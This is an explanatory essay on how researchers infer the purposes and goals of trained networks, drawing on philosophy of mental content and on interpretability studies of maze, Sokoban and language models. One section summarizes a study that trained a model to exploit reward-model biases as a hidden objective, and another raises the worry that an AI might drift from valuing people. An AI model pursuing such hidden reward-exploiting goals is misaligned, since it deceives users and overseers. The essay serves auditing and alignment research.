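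Step 4 resembles how we make sense of other people. *Value Systematization*, an essay on a similar process, points out that someone's behaviour may make little sense until we recognise their hidden motivation. The neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which together rank the right answer first, come close to a real example of this in a network.

Some heuristics have no joint purpose that anyone can find. Ruthenis's examples are a taste in fruit and an opinion on the Oxford comma. The purposes of such heuristics stay separate, and if two conflict, the strengths of the heuristics determine the trade-off. If one purpose always loses, the agent may be able to break it into parts and recombine them. For example, a smoker who wants to be healthy might realise that smoking was a way to relax and feel cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead.

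### The vain man's cars and pillows

One of Ruthenis's examples is a vain man who grew up rich and learned to like expensive cars and silk pillows. Suppose one heuristic makes him replace his car when it starts to look old, and another makes him replace any cotton pillow with a silk one. He notices that both make him look important, and concludes that he really valued status. On Ruthenis's account, the man's desire for status is now about as strong as the two old desires together, and he cares about cars and pillows only as signs of status.

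Suppose an expensive car is worth 6 points of status in his home town and silk pillows are worth 4. He then moves to a port where the car is worth 1 point and the pillows nothing, but a yacht is worth 6 and champagne 4. He can afford two luxuries.

| What he aims for | Buys at home | Status at home | Buys in the port | Status in the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car and pillows | Car and pillows | 10 | Car and pillows | 1 |
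| Status | Car and pillows | 10 | Yacht and champagne | 10 |

At home he buys the same things either way, so we can't tell from his purchases there whether he has dropped the old targets. His purchases would differ between the two cases only when cars and pillows stop bringing status.

Dropping an intermediate target can even reverse a behaviour. Ruthenis imagines someone with an instinctive aversion to murder who decides that she really has it because she dislikes people dying. She might then be willing to kill a serial killer, which the original aversion would have ruled out. Ruthenis worries that an AI that learned to value humanity could similarly decide that it valued people only as examples of something more abstract, and replace them with something else.

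The vain man's conclusion becomes partly true because he then acts on it. Ruthenis suggests that in people, the new desire also takes over the rewards that reinforced the old desires, so the old ones may die out. A researcher's conclusion about a network does not change the network in this way. If the network's weights are fixed, its original heuristics will keep producing the old behaviour unless another part of the network can override them. For example, if the minus sign came to mean something else, the arithmetic neurons would presumably keep promoting the old answers, even though their joint purpose was to get the answer right.

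In a long critique under the post, a commenter asks why a heuristic that values humans would support plans in which people die. Ruthenis replies that it wouldn't, but that in an advanced agent, the planner's interpretation of the heuristics would matter more than the heuristics themselves. Another commenter expects the older heuristics to resist being replaced. Ruthenis answers that most heuristics only deal with the situation at hand, so an impulse to escape death would not protect itself from later revision. But Ruthenis agrees that some people refuse to give up their moral rules for a more general principle. Neither side offers experimental evidence, so it remains unclear whether a trained network would drop its intermediate targets.

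### Heuristics that survive without raising reward

The argument's first premise, that training keeps a heuristic because it raises reward, is too strong. A reader of a related post, *In Defense of Wrapper Minds* (2022), objected that training can leave an agent unchanged for other reasons. For example, if the agent stops exploring, it may never try the actions that would have led training to change it. An agent could also pursue something that merely correlates with reward.

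Ruthenis describes heuristics as statements that a certain action in a certain situation goes with higher reward. The critical commenter makes a similar point about this description, arguing that heuristics reflect only what was true in some of the situations that came up in training. Ruthenis offers to call them evidence of such facts instead.

These objections weaken the premise but not the conclusion, because if a heuristic can persist through training without reliably raising reward, then reward is an even worse summary of what the heuristic does.

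### How near the target should be

The critical commenter also asks whether there would be just one heuristic for all of chess. Ruthenis agrees that in practice there would be many. In that case, each one's machinery may refer to a more immediate goal than winning, such as keeping the king safe, and winning is a purpose we can attribute only to the heuristics together.

If we identified a heuristic's purpose only by how steady its effects are, we would choose an effect even closer to the heuristic, such as the program's next move. A heuristic that fully determines that move has a perfectly steady effect on it, so the purpose of every such heuristic would be to do whatever it does. Ruthenis's definition of a target avoids this in many cases, because a target is a variable together with a value. A good chess heuristic leads to different moves in different positions but wins most games, so its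 target can be a win but not any particular move.

The definition is less helpful for simpler heuristics. Suppose a heuristic makes the program castle whenever its king is exposed. Castling usually moves the king to a safer place, so the heuristic's target could be either castling or the king's safety. A researcher could make castling illegal and see whether the heuristic makes the program protect the king in some other way. If it doesn't, the researcher has no reason to give the heuristic a target beyond castling.

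Ruthenis also assumes that a heuristic fires more strongly the further its variable is from the target. The critical commenter sees no reason for this to be strictly true, and Ruthenis replies that the argument requires only a preference for some states over others. The reply is reasonable, but it makes step 3 harder to apply, because if a heuristic always pushes a variable upwards, there is no particular value for the researcher to find.

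### Quantities that stay constant together

Combining two heuristics raises a different problem. Suppose the fruit sorter also packs crates. One heuristic puts 20 large apples in each crate, and another adds 20 small ones. Large apples weigh 200 grams and small ones 100, so every crate weighs

20 × 200 + 20 × 100 = 6,000 grams

The heuristics jointly keep the number of apples at 40 and the share of large apples at one half. Every quantity that depends only on these two is therefore constant as well, including the weight, which stays at 6 kilograms. Step 4 suggests that the heuristics' purpose is to keep the weight at 6 kilograms, but it gives no reason to choose the weight over the other constant quantities.

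The evidence would be better if the numbers of apples varied and the weight didn't. A crate of 25 large and 10 small apples also weighs 6 kilograms, and so does a crate of 15 large and 30 small. If the sorter packed all three kinds of crate, that would be hard to explain unless the sorter was controlling the weight. The researcher could also switch to a variety whose large apples weigh 250 grams. Crates with 20 of each size would then weigh 7 kilograms, so a sorter that controlled the weight would pack fewer apples.

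The vain man's purchases are ambiguous in the same way. Cars, silk pillows, yachts and champagne are pleasant as well as prestigious, so he might have bought them for pleasure rather than prestige. To find out, someone could offer him a luxury car on condition that nobody else learns about it.

Ruthenis accepts that several sets of purposes may fit the same heuristics. Ruthenis thinks this is probably harmless when the heuristics are a person's, because any of the sets should be a fair account of what the person wants. It could be dangerous when they are an AI's, because perhaps only some of the sets would be safe for people.

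### Why the order of combination matters

Ruthenis describes someone with three equally strong reactions to spiders: they like looking at them, like learning about them, and want to run away when one is near. The person lives in a country with few spiders, so the fear rarely arises. They read about spiders online, look at pictures of them and conclude, "I like spiders." Then they move to a country full of spiders and discover that they are afraid of them. They might decide that they like spiders only from a distance, or suppress the fear altogether. If all three reactions had been equally common from the start, they might have decided that spiders are kind of neat but frightening.

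The order in which reactions are combined matters because "I like spiders" covers situations that the evidence for it did not. The first two reactions were to pictures and facts, and gave no information about how the person would react to a real spider on the wall, which is easy to forget once the general statement has replaced them. If combining reactions only meant adding up their strengths, the order would not matter, because (1 + 1) − 1 = 1 + (1 − 1).

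A researcher can keep the original records and redo the analysis with every heuristic included. Ruthenis suggests that an AI with fixed weights could correct itself in a similar way, since its original heuristics would still be there. Neither remedy helps with a heuristic that never fired on the inputs studied. BERT's neuron 221 seemed to be about song meanings until researchers tried other text. A joint purpose inferred from too narrow a set of situations can be just as misleading.

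### Skills and values

Ruthenis also considers whether a heuristic for folding blankets is a value or only a skill. It may well pass a test for control, since it reliably produces a folded blanket and might start again if someone shook the blanket out. It seems odd to call this a value, but an agent with many heuristics for winning at chess could reasonably suppose that it was made to win at chess and that it values winning. Ruthenis concludes that blanket folding is also a value, but too weak to have much influence.

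We can avoid this odd conclusion by keeping the purpose of a heuristic separate from what the agent values. A hotel worker's folding habit is for folding blankets, even if the worker cares only about getting paid. The chess example is consistent with this. If good ways of playing are the same whatever a player's reasons for wanting to win, then we cannot tell from those heuristics whether an agent values winning itself or wins for the sake of something else.

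### Flies, food or small dark moving things

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about what mental states represent. When something small and dark moves past a frog, usually a fly or another edible insect, a signal in the frog's visual system makes the frog snap at it. The signal could therefore mean "fly", "food", or just "small, dark, moving thing". The choice determines what counts as a mistake. If an experimenter rolls a dark pellet past the frog, the signal is wrong if it means "food" but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

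Evolution doesn't obviously settle the question, because the same snaps caught flies, food and small dark moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates part of the difficulty with antelopes that evolved a new form of haemoglobin. The haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, so they could move to higher ground and richer pasture, which made them healthier and more likely to survive and reproduce. All of these effects helped explain why selection favoured it.

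A chess heuristic that raises reward by winning games is in the same position. Both the winning and the reward help explain why training kept it, so on the selected-effects theory both are candidates for its function. This leaves a gap in the argument for the nearer variable. The last step is an inference from the best summary of what a heuristic does, which is a claim about its causal role, to what the heuristic is for.

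The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports these answers to the frog problem:

| Philosopher | What the frog's signal means | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Karen Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | The visual system responds to these features and can't detect nutrition |
| Ruth Millikan | Food | Snapping helped the frog's ancestors by providing food |
| Manolo Martínez | Something like "a fly" | This natural kind explains why the other properties so often occur together |
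| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving food | All of these properties helped to cause the selection |
| Bergman | Nothing so exact | The uncertainty is acceptable, and similar to vagueness |

Neander's answer favours the nearer variable and helps decide how near it should be. The frog's visual system responds to light on the retina as well as to the object that reflects it. Neander chooses the object, because selection favoured responding to the light only as a means of responding to the object. If we apply the same idea to heuristics, the target is the furthest variable the machinery responds to. A chess heuristic responds to the position on the board but not to what the server records, so its target would be something about the game. The analogy is imperfect, because Neander's theory is about what causes a signal, while a target is something a heuristic brings about. Still, this seems a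 better reason than steadiness to choose the nearer variable, because it doesn't make the move itself the target.

Millikan's approach favours the more distant variable. The frog's signal means "food" because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when food was there. The equivalent for a chess heuristic would probably be reward, because training would not have kept the heuristic if winning had brought no reward.

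David Papineau's theory starts with desires and defines them by their effects, which makes them closer to heuristics. A desire for food leads to bodily movements, then eating, then the absorption of nutrients, and finally better chances of survival and reproduction. Papineau picks the immediate effect at the lowest level of description at which the desire still appears as a single part. This favours a variable nearer in the causal chain, but which one depends on how we divide up the system. The effect is winning if we treat all of the program's chess-playing machinery as one part, but if we divide it into many heuristics, the effect of one of them may be only that the king is safer.

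Nicholas Shea's theory comes closest to a test for control. It looks for outcomes that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions, and that selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature does not. Shea's requirements might not distinguish winning from reward, though, because the chess program achieves both across many games if the server works well.

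### When the nearer variable predicts better

Research on toads, which catch prey much as frogs do, supports Neander's answer. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (Egan, 2022) describes cells in the toad's midbrain that respond to worm-like shapes moving lengthwise. Prey that doesn't look like this doesn't activate them, so "moving worm-like thing" is a better description of what they respond to than "prey" or "toad food".

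Egan thinks this should end the argument among philosophers who base meaning on function, but doubts that function has any explanatory role here. To explain how toads recognise prey, researchers have to find the relevant cells and specify exactly what activates them. They must also explain how this helps the toad in its normal environment, where things that look like moving worms are often food. They don't need to know what evolution selected the cells for.

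This is convincing for the toad, whose machinery researchers know well. They rarely know a trained network that well, so a claim about purpose is still useful as a guess about how the network will behave in untested situations.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Pietroski, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how such a guess can fail. The kimu are colour-blind creatures. A mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps the kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's response to red therefore represents a place without snorf. But these kimu would eagerly approach a red flag even if it stood in a crowd of snorf.

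When cars stop bringing status, the vain man gives up cars and finds another way to get status, whereas the kimu keep following red even when it no longer goes with safety. In their usual environments, each reaches both the nearer variable (cars or red) and the further one (status or safety). They differ in whether they find a new route to the further variable when the old one fails.

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a creature must have a similar ability in order to represent distant things at all. His example was a kind of bacterium that avoids oxygen by following tiny internal magnets down to the sediment on the ocean floor. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead the bacteria upwards to their deaths. Because they have only one way of finding oxygen-free water, we can't tell whether their magnets are supposed to indicate where there is no oxygen or just the direction of the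 magnetic field. Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing.

For a trained network, the nearer variable is the safer label until an experiment like this supports the further one. A photograph of a half-full bin stops the fruit sorter from refilling the real bin, so for now we should say the component is for keeping the bin looking half full. Suppose the owner then blocks the camera's view of the bin, and the sorter switches to counting the fruit it sends there and still keeps the bin half full. That would be a good reason to say the refilling is for keeping the bin stocked, and that watching the bin was only one way of doing it.

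## When a network can be said to have a goal

If the fruit sorter keeps its bin half full even with the camera blocked, we have a good idea what its refilling is for. That still doesn't show that the sorter has a goal. A goal, in the strict sense, is an outcome that a system represents and uses to choose among its actions. To show that a network has one, researchers need evidence for three things:

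1. Part of the network represents an outcome, such as a half-full bin.
2. The network chooses actions according to whether they lead to that outcome.
3. When someone changes the representation so that it stands for a different outcome, the network's behaviour changes to bring about the new one.

A hypothetical robot at position 5 on a numbered track can move one step left or right, and it stores a number, g. It predicts where each action would take it and picks the action that leaves it closest to g. If g is 8, a step right leaves it 2 steps away and a step left leaves it 4 away, so it goes right. If we overwrite g with 2, it goes left. A second robot simply moves towards a lamp at position 8. It makes the same journey as the first robot does when g is 8, but it stores no outcome that we could overwrite.

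A thermostat comes close to having a goal by this standard. It stores a target temperature, and turning the dial changes the temperature the room settles at. But it doesn't compare the effects of different actions, so if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would keep running the cooler even as the room got colder.

The thermostat also shows how the third test can mislead. A lamp beside the sensor also changed the room's temperature, but it did so by altering the sensor's reading while the target temperature stayed at 20. In a trained network, nobody has labelled which parts encode a target and which encode information about the current state, so an experimenter whose edit redirects the network's behaviour may not know which of the two the edit has changed.

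### Measuring goals from behaviour

Some researchers leave the inside of the system alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Choose a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. For a mouse, it might give +1 for getting cheese and −1 for missing it.
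2. Work out how a mouse with that utility function would behave at each level of competence, if its behaviour were otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the level that best predicts the real mouse's choices, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

goal-directedness = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)

Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right equally often, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the score measures only how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

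A high score doesn't show that a system meets any of the three conditions, since a mouse with a simple reflex towards the smell of cheese could also score highly. The score also depends on which variables the researcher includes. For example, if we count a system's own actions as outcomes, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a distant variable only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer variable as for the distant one. In the example of the chess program with the faulty server, suppose a recorded win is worth 1 and the server records 60% of wins. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6, so we can make the same predictions by supposing the program aims for wins as by supposing it aims for recorded wins. The program could therefore never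 score higher for reward than for winning, even if it represented its reward and played only to get it.

The measure can also identify a narrower goal than the one a system was built for. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues extended the rewarded area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The best policy went to the nearest rewarded squares and ignored the rest. As the area grew, the policy's score for the full area fell. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because a function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted the behaviour better.

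A system's beliefs cause further trouble. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on what an observer can infer when an agent's internal model of the world may differ from the real one. Suppose that half of the sorter's fruit goes to a cold room, where 80% of it sells, and half goes to a warm room, where 40% sells. Someone else chooses the rooms. The sorter might conclude that cold rooms are better. But it might instead believe that all the fruit in the cold room would have sold from the warm room, and that none of the fruit in the warm room would have sold from the cold one. It would then expect these sales:

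all fruit in the cold room: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 40%

all fruit in the warm room: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%

Both beliefs fit every recorded sale. If the owner lets the sorter choose the room, a sorter with the second belief will pick the warm one to sell more fruit, and the owner may conclude that the sorter wants the fruit to rot. One of Bellot and colleagues' proofs uses a model of this kind, which matches everything observed but assigns extreme values to situations that never occurred.

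MacDermott and colleagues accept that looking inside a network might identify its goals more reliably than behavioural methods when situations change, though in 2024 they thought behavioural methods were more practical.

### The cheese or the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to look for goals inside a network. The network takes a picture of a maze as input, and training rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top-right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

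Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time from three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the corner. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps it took to get there.

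A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the replacement changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.

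They then raised a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze. This gave them only partial control, which they measured by averaging the network's probability of taking each correct step towards a chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, a network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry information about where the cheese is.

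These results are good evidence that the network uses the cheese's position to choose its moves. They are weaker evidence of a represented goal, because the channels may be more like the thermostat's sensor than its dial. An edit might work by making the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else, without changing what makes it approach cheese.

Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports this reading. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the network less likely to go to the cheese, often in the same way as hiding the cheese would. Adding it had no effect, though we would expect it to make the network pursue cheese more if the vector controlled the strength of that pursuit.

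### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Several groups have studied a type of recurrent network that plays the game well, although its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network's activations predict its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

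In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to read the network's plan square by square. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter each square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square. Together the predictions formed connected routes, often from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before moving, as we would expect if the network was still working them out.

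To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for a step along the long route to the activations for that route's first square. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

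| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, with random directions | Box takes the long route | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of this type builds plans. Individual channels represent moves in one direction, and a high activation at a square means a box or the player will leave that square in the channel's direction. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can form. When the researchers made the activations at a wall positive, the network planned a route through it.

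This is some of the best evidence of planning inside a network, and it supports the second condition well. The route edits don't test the third condition, because the boxes still end up on the targets. An experimenter could test it by editing the channels that mark target squares and checking whether the network pushes a box to an empty square, though such an edit might work by making the network detect a target that isn't there.

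Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a network that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They also found that what it represents differs from what training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, and the network tends to take short routes, so a utility function that penalises steps should predict its behaviour well. But the activations that determine the route don't record its length. Shorter routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. An observer who saw only the network's behaviour could easily think it counted steps when choosing a route.

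### A rhyme chosen before the line

The clearest example of redirection comes from a language model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between by promoting features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a test on 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually fitted the rest of the line to the word. After a first line about moonlight, for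 example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about a path lit up for "a lone white rabbit".

This result is hard to explain as a change in what the model perceives, because the line about the carrot doesn't mention a rabbit. The features represent a word the model has yet to write, and changing them changes both the ending and the words leading up to it. All three conditions seem to hold, at least for the length of one line.

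The injected word can also break the rhyme that a planned word normally completes. In the moonlight poem, the first line ended in "light", and injecting "green" made the second line end in "verdant green". Rhyme normally helps determine which word the model plans, but once "green" was injected, the model wrote towards that word. The goal in this experiment was therefore to end on a particular word, and we can't infer from it that the model also represents "make the lines rhyme" as an outcome.

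There are two reasons for caution. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. It is also unclear how much the model compares different ways of reaching the planned word. It may just have learned that "like a" often comes before "rabbit". Researchers could test this by stopping the model from using "like" and seeing whether it reaches "rabbit" by another route.

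### A useless key

An agent's goal has to guide many separate actions, whereas a planned word lasts for one line. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved around a grid one step at a time. The prompt contained a text map of the grid and an instruction to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance.

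In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

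Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt is another possible cause, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. Removing those lines would help distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, it would be premature to say the model has a goal of collecting keys.

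The researchers also used probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and 75.7% at best, while a linear probe identified 39.1%. On average, the nonlinear probe placed the player and the goal less than two steps from their true positions. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its next move.

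A separate decoder predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned and 41.5% before, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that is a low baseline, since guesses based on the goal's rough location could do much better.

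If the model acts on the decoded map, the moves it gets wrong on the real grid should be right on that map. On average, 57.9% of them were. However, many moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. We can compare the two groups by combining the reported percentages. On 7 × 7 grids, 2.7% of moves were wrong on the real grid, and 48.3% of those were right on the decoded map, so only about 1.3% of all moves were right on the decoded map alone. About 8.6% were right on the real grid alone. On 15 × 15 grids, each figure was about 13%. The decoded map did not account for more of the moves than the real grid did at any grid size.

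Arghal and colleagues ran a causal test. They made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the player or the goal, which changed the best move, and patched activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. This changed the model's move every time they patched all layers at once, but never in 456 attempts at patching a single layer.

The second result is less informative than it sounds, because replacing every layer's activations at the last token before the answer also replaces the final activation from which the model computes its answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the map's tokens is close to showing the model the other map. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the model uses the information that the probes decoded. The failures don't show that the information is unused, because other layers and tokens may hold copies of it.

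### A hidden objective that the researchers chose

In all these studies, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, dealt with this problem by giving a model an objective. They trained it to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, even by doing things users wouldn't want.

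The model learned about the supposed biases of reward models from invented documents, one of which said that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents. This is good evidence for the second condition, because the model's actions changed to match its new information about what reward models score highly. Separate habits, one for each bias it had practised exploiting, wouldn't explain why it exploited the others.

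Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. Some of the successful work used features from sparse autoencoders. But because these teams could also search the training data, their success doesn't show that they could have identified the objective from activations alone.

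### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument concerns granularity, or how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be content to eat it later. We can always add another detail, and the mouse's behaviour so far will usually fit several versions of the goal.

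This is a serious problem for behavioural measures, as the grid with the enlarged reward area showed, but some descriptions are still better than others. In the maze network's training, going to the cheese and going to the corner were almost the same thing, and moving the cheese separated them. Other experiments could separate "this piece" from "any piece". A researcher who attributes a goal should therefore say which alternatives the experiments have ruled out, and leave the finer details open.

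Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the environment partly determines what a goal is. A mouse might search for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. This resembles the problem of the frog and the fly, and the three conditions don't solve it. They can show that a representation guides the mouse's behaviour, but not whether it stands for cheese or for yellow things. Giving the mouse white cheese and a yellow sponge would at least show which of the two it pursues.

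They add that an animal may not need to represent a goal, citing a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which cells in mouse brains tracked the animal's progress through a task. If such cells were enough to guide a mouse to the end of a task, the mouse would have a target without having a goal in the strict sense. So failing to find a represented outcome in a system doesn't mean that its behaviour is aimless or safe.

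Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking inside networks because different mechanisms can implement the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realizability. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

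The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a network's weights can determine its task without showing it in any obvious way. Take a network with one hidden unit and an output of v × w × x. Suppose the first task requires v × w = 2 and the second requires v × w = −2:

| Task | v | w | v × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| First | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | −2 | −2 |
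| Second | −1 | 2 | −2 |

No linear classifier that takes v and w as inputs can separate the two tasks, because each weight is positive half the time in both. But multiplying the weights identifies the task, and so does running the network on a single example. With more hidden units, the same calculation can be arranged in many more ways, so even a nonlinear classifier may need far more than 1,000 training examples. Anyone could still probably identify the task by running each network on data from both tasks and seeing which data it classified correctly.

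The studies of mazes, Sokoban and poems also measured activations, which change with the input, and then intervened on them. Failure to decode a task from weights is weak evidence about what those methods can find. A network that sorts points into two classes also doesn't have a goal in the strict sense, because it doesn't choose actions to bring about an outcome, so these networks may have had no goals to detect.

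Multiple realizability is a better argument against a universal goal detector, one trained on some networks and applied to others. But networks can be more alike than the argument suggests. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path-extending weights in four more independently trained Sokoban networks. All five networks had the same design, however, so the result doesn't show how similar the mechanisms would be in networks of different kinds.

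Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how agents behave in realistic simulations instead of looking for goals inside the agents. This would help find dangerous behaviour, whatever causes it. But a simulation provides only more behaviour, so the limits that Bellot and colleagues describe would still apply when the agent moves to a new situation.

A better test of a represented goal would use one network with two possible goals. Researchers could train a maze network to go to the cheese when it hears a high tone and to the corner when it hears a low one. They would run it twice in the same maze, once with each tone, and look for activations that differ between the runs after the tone has stopped. If swapping only those activations also swapped the destinations, the edit couldn't have worked by changing where the network represents the cheese or the corner, since both are in the same place in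 each run. They could then block the usual route and see whether the network finds another way to the new destination.
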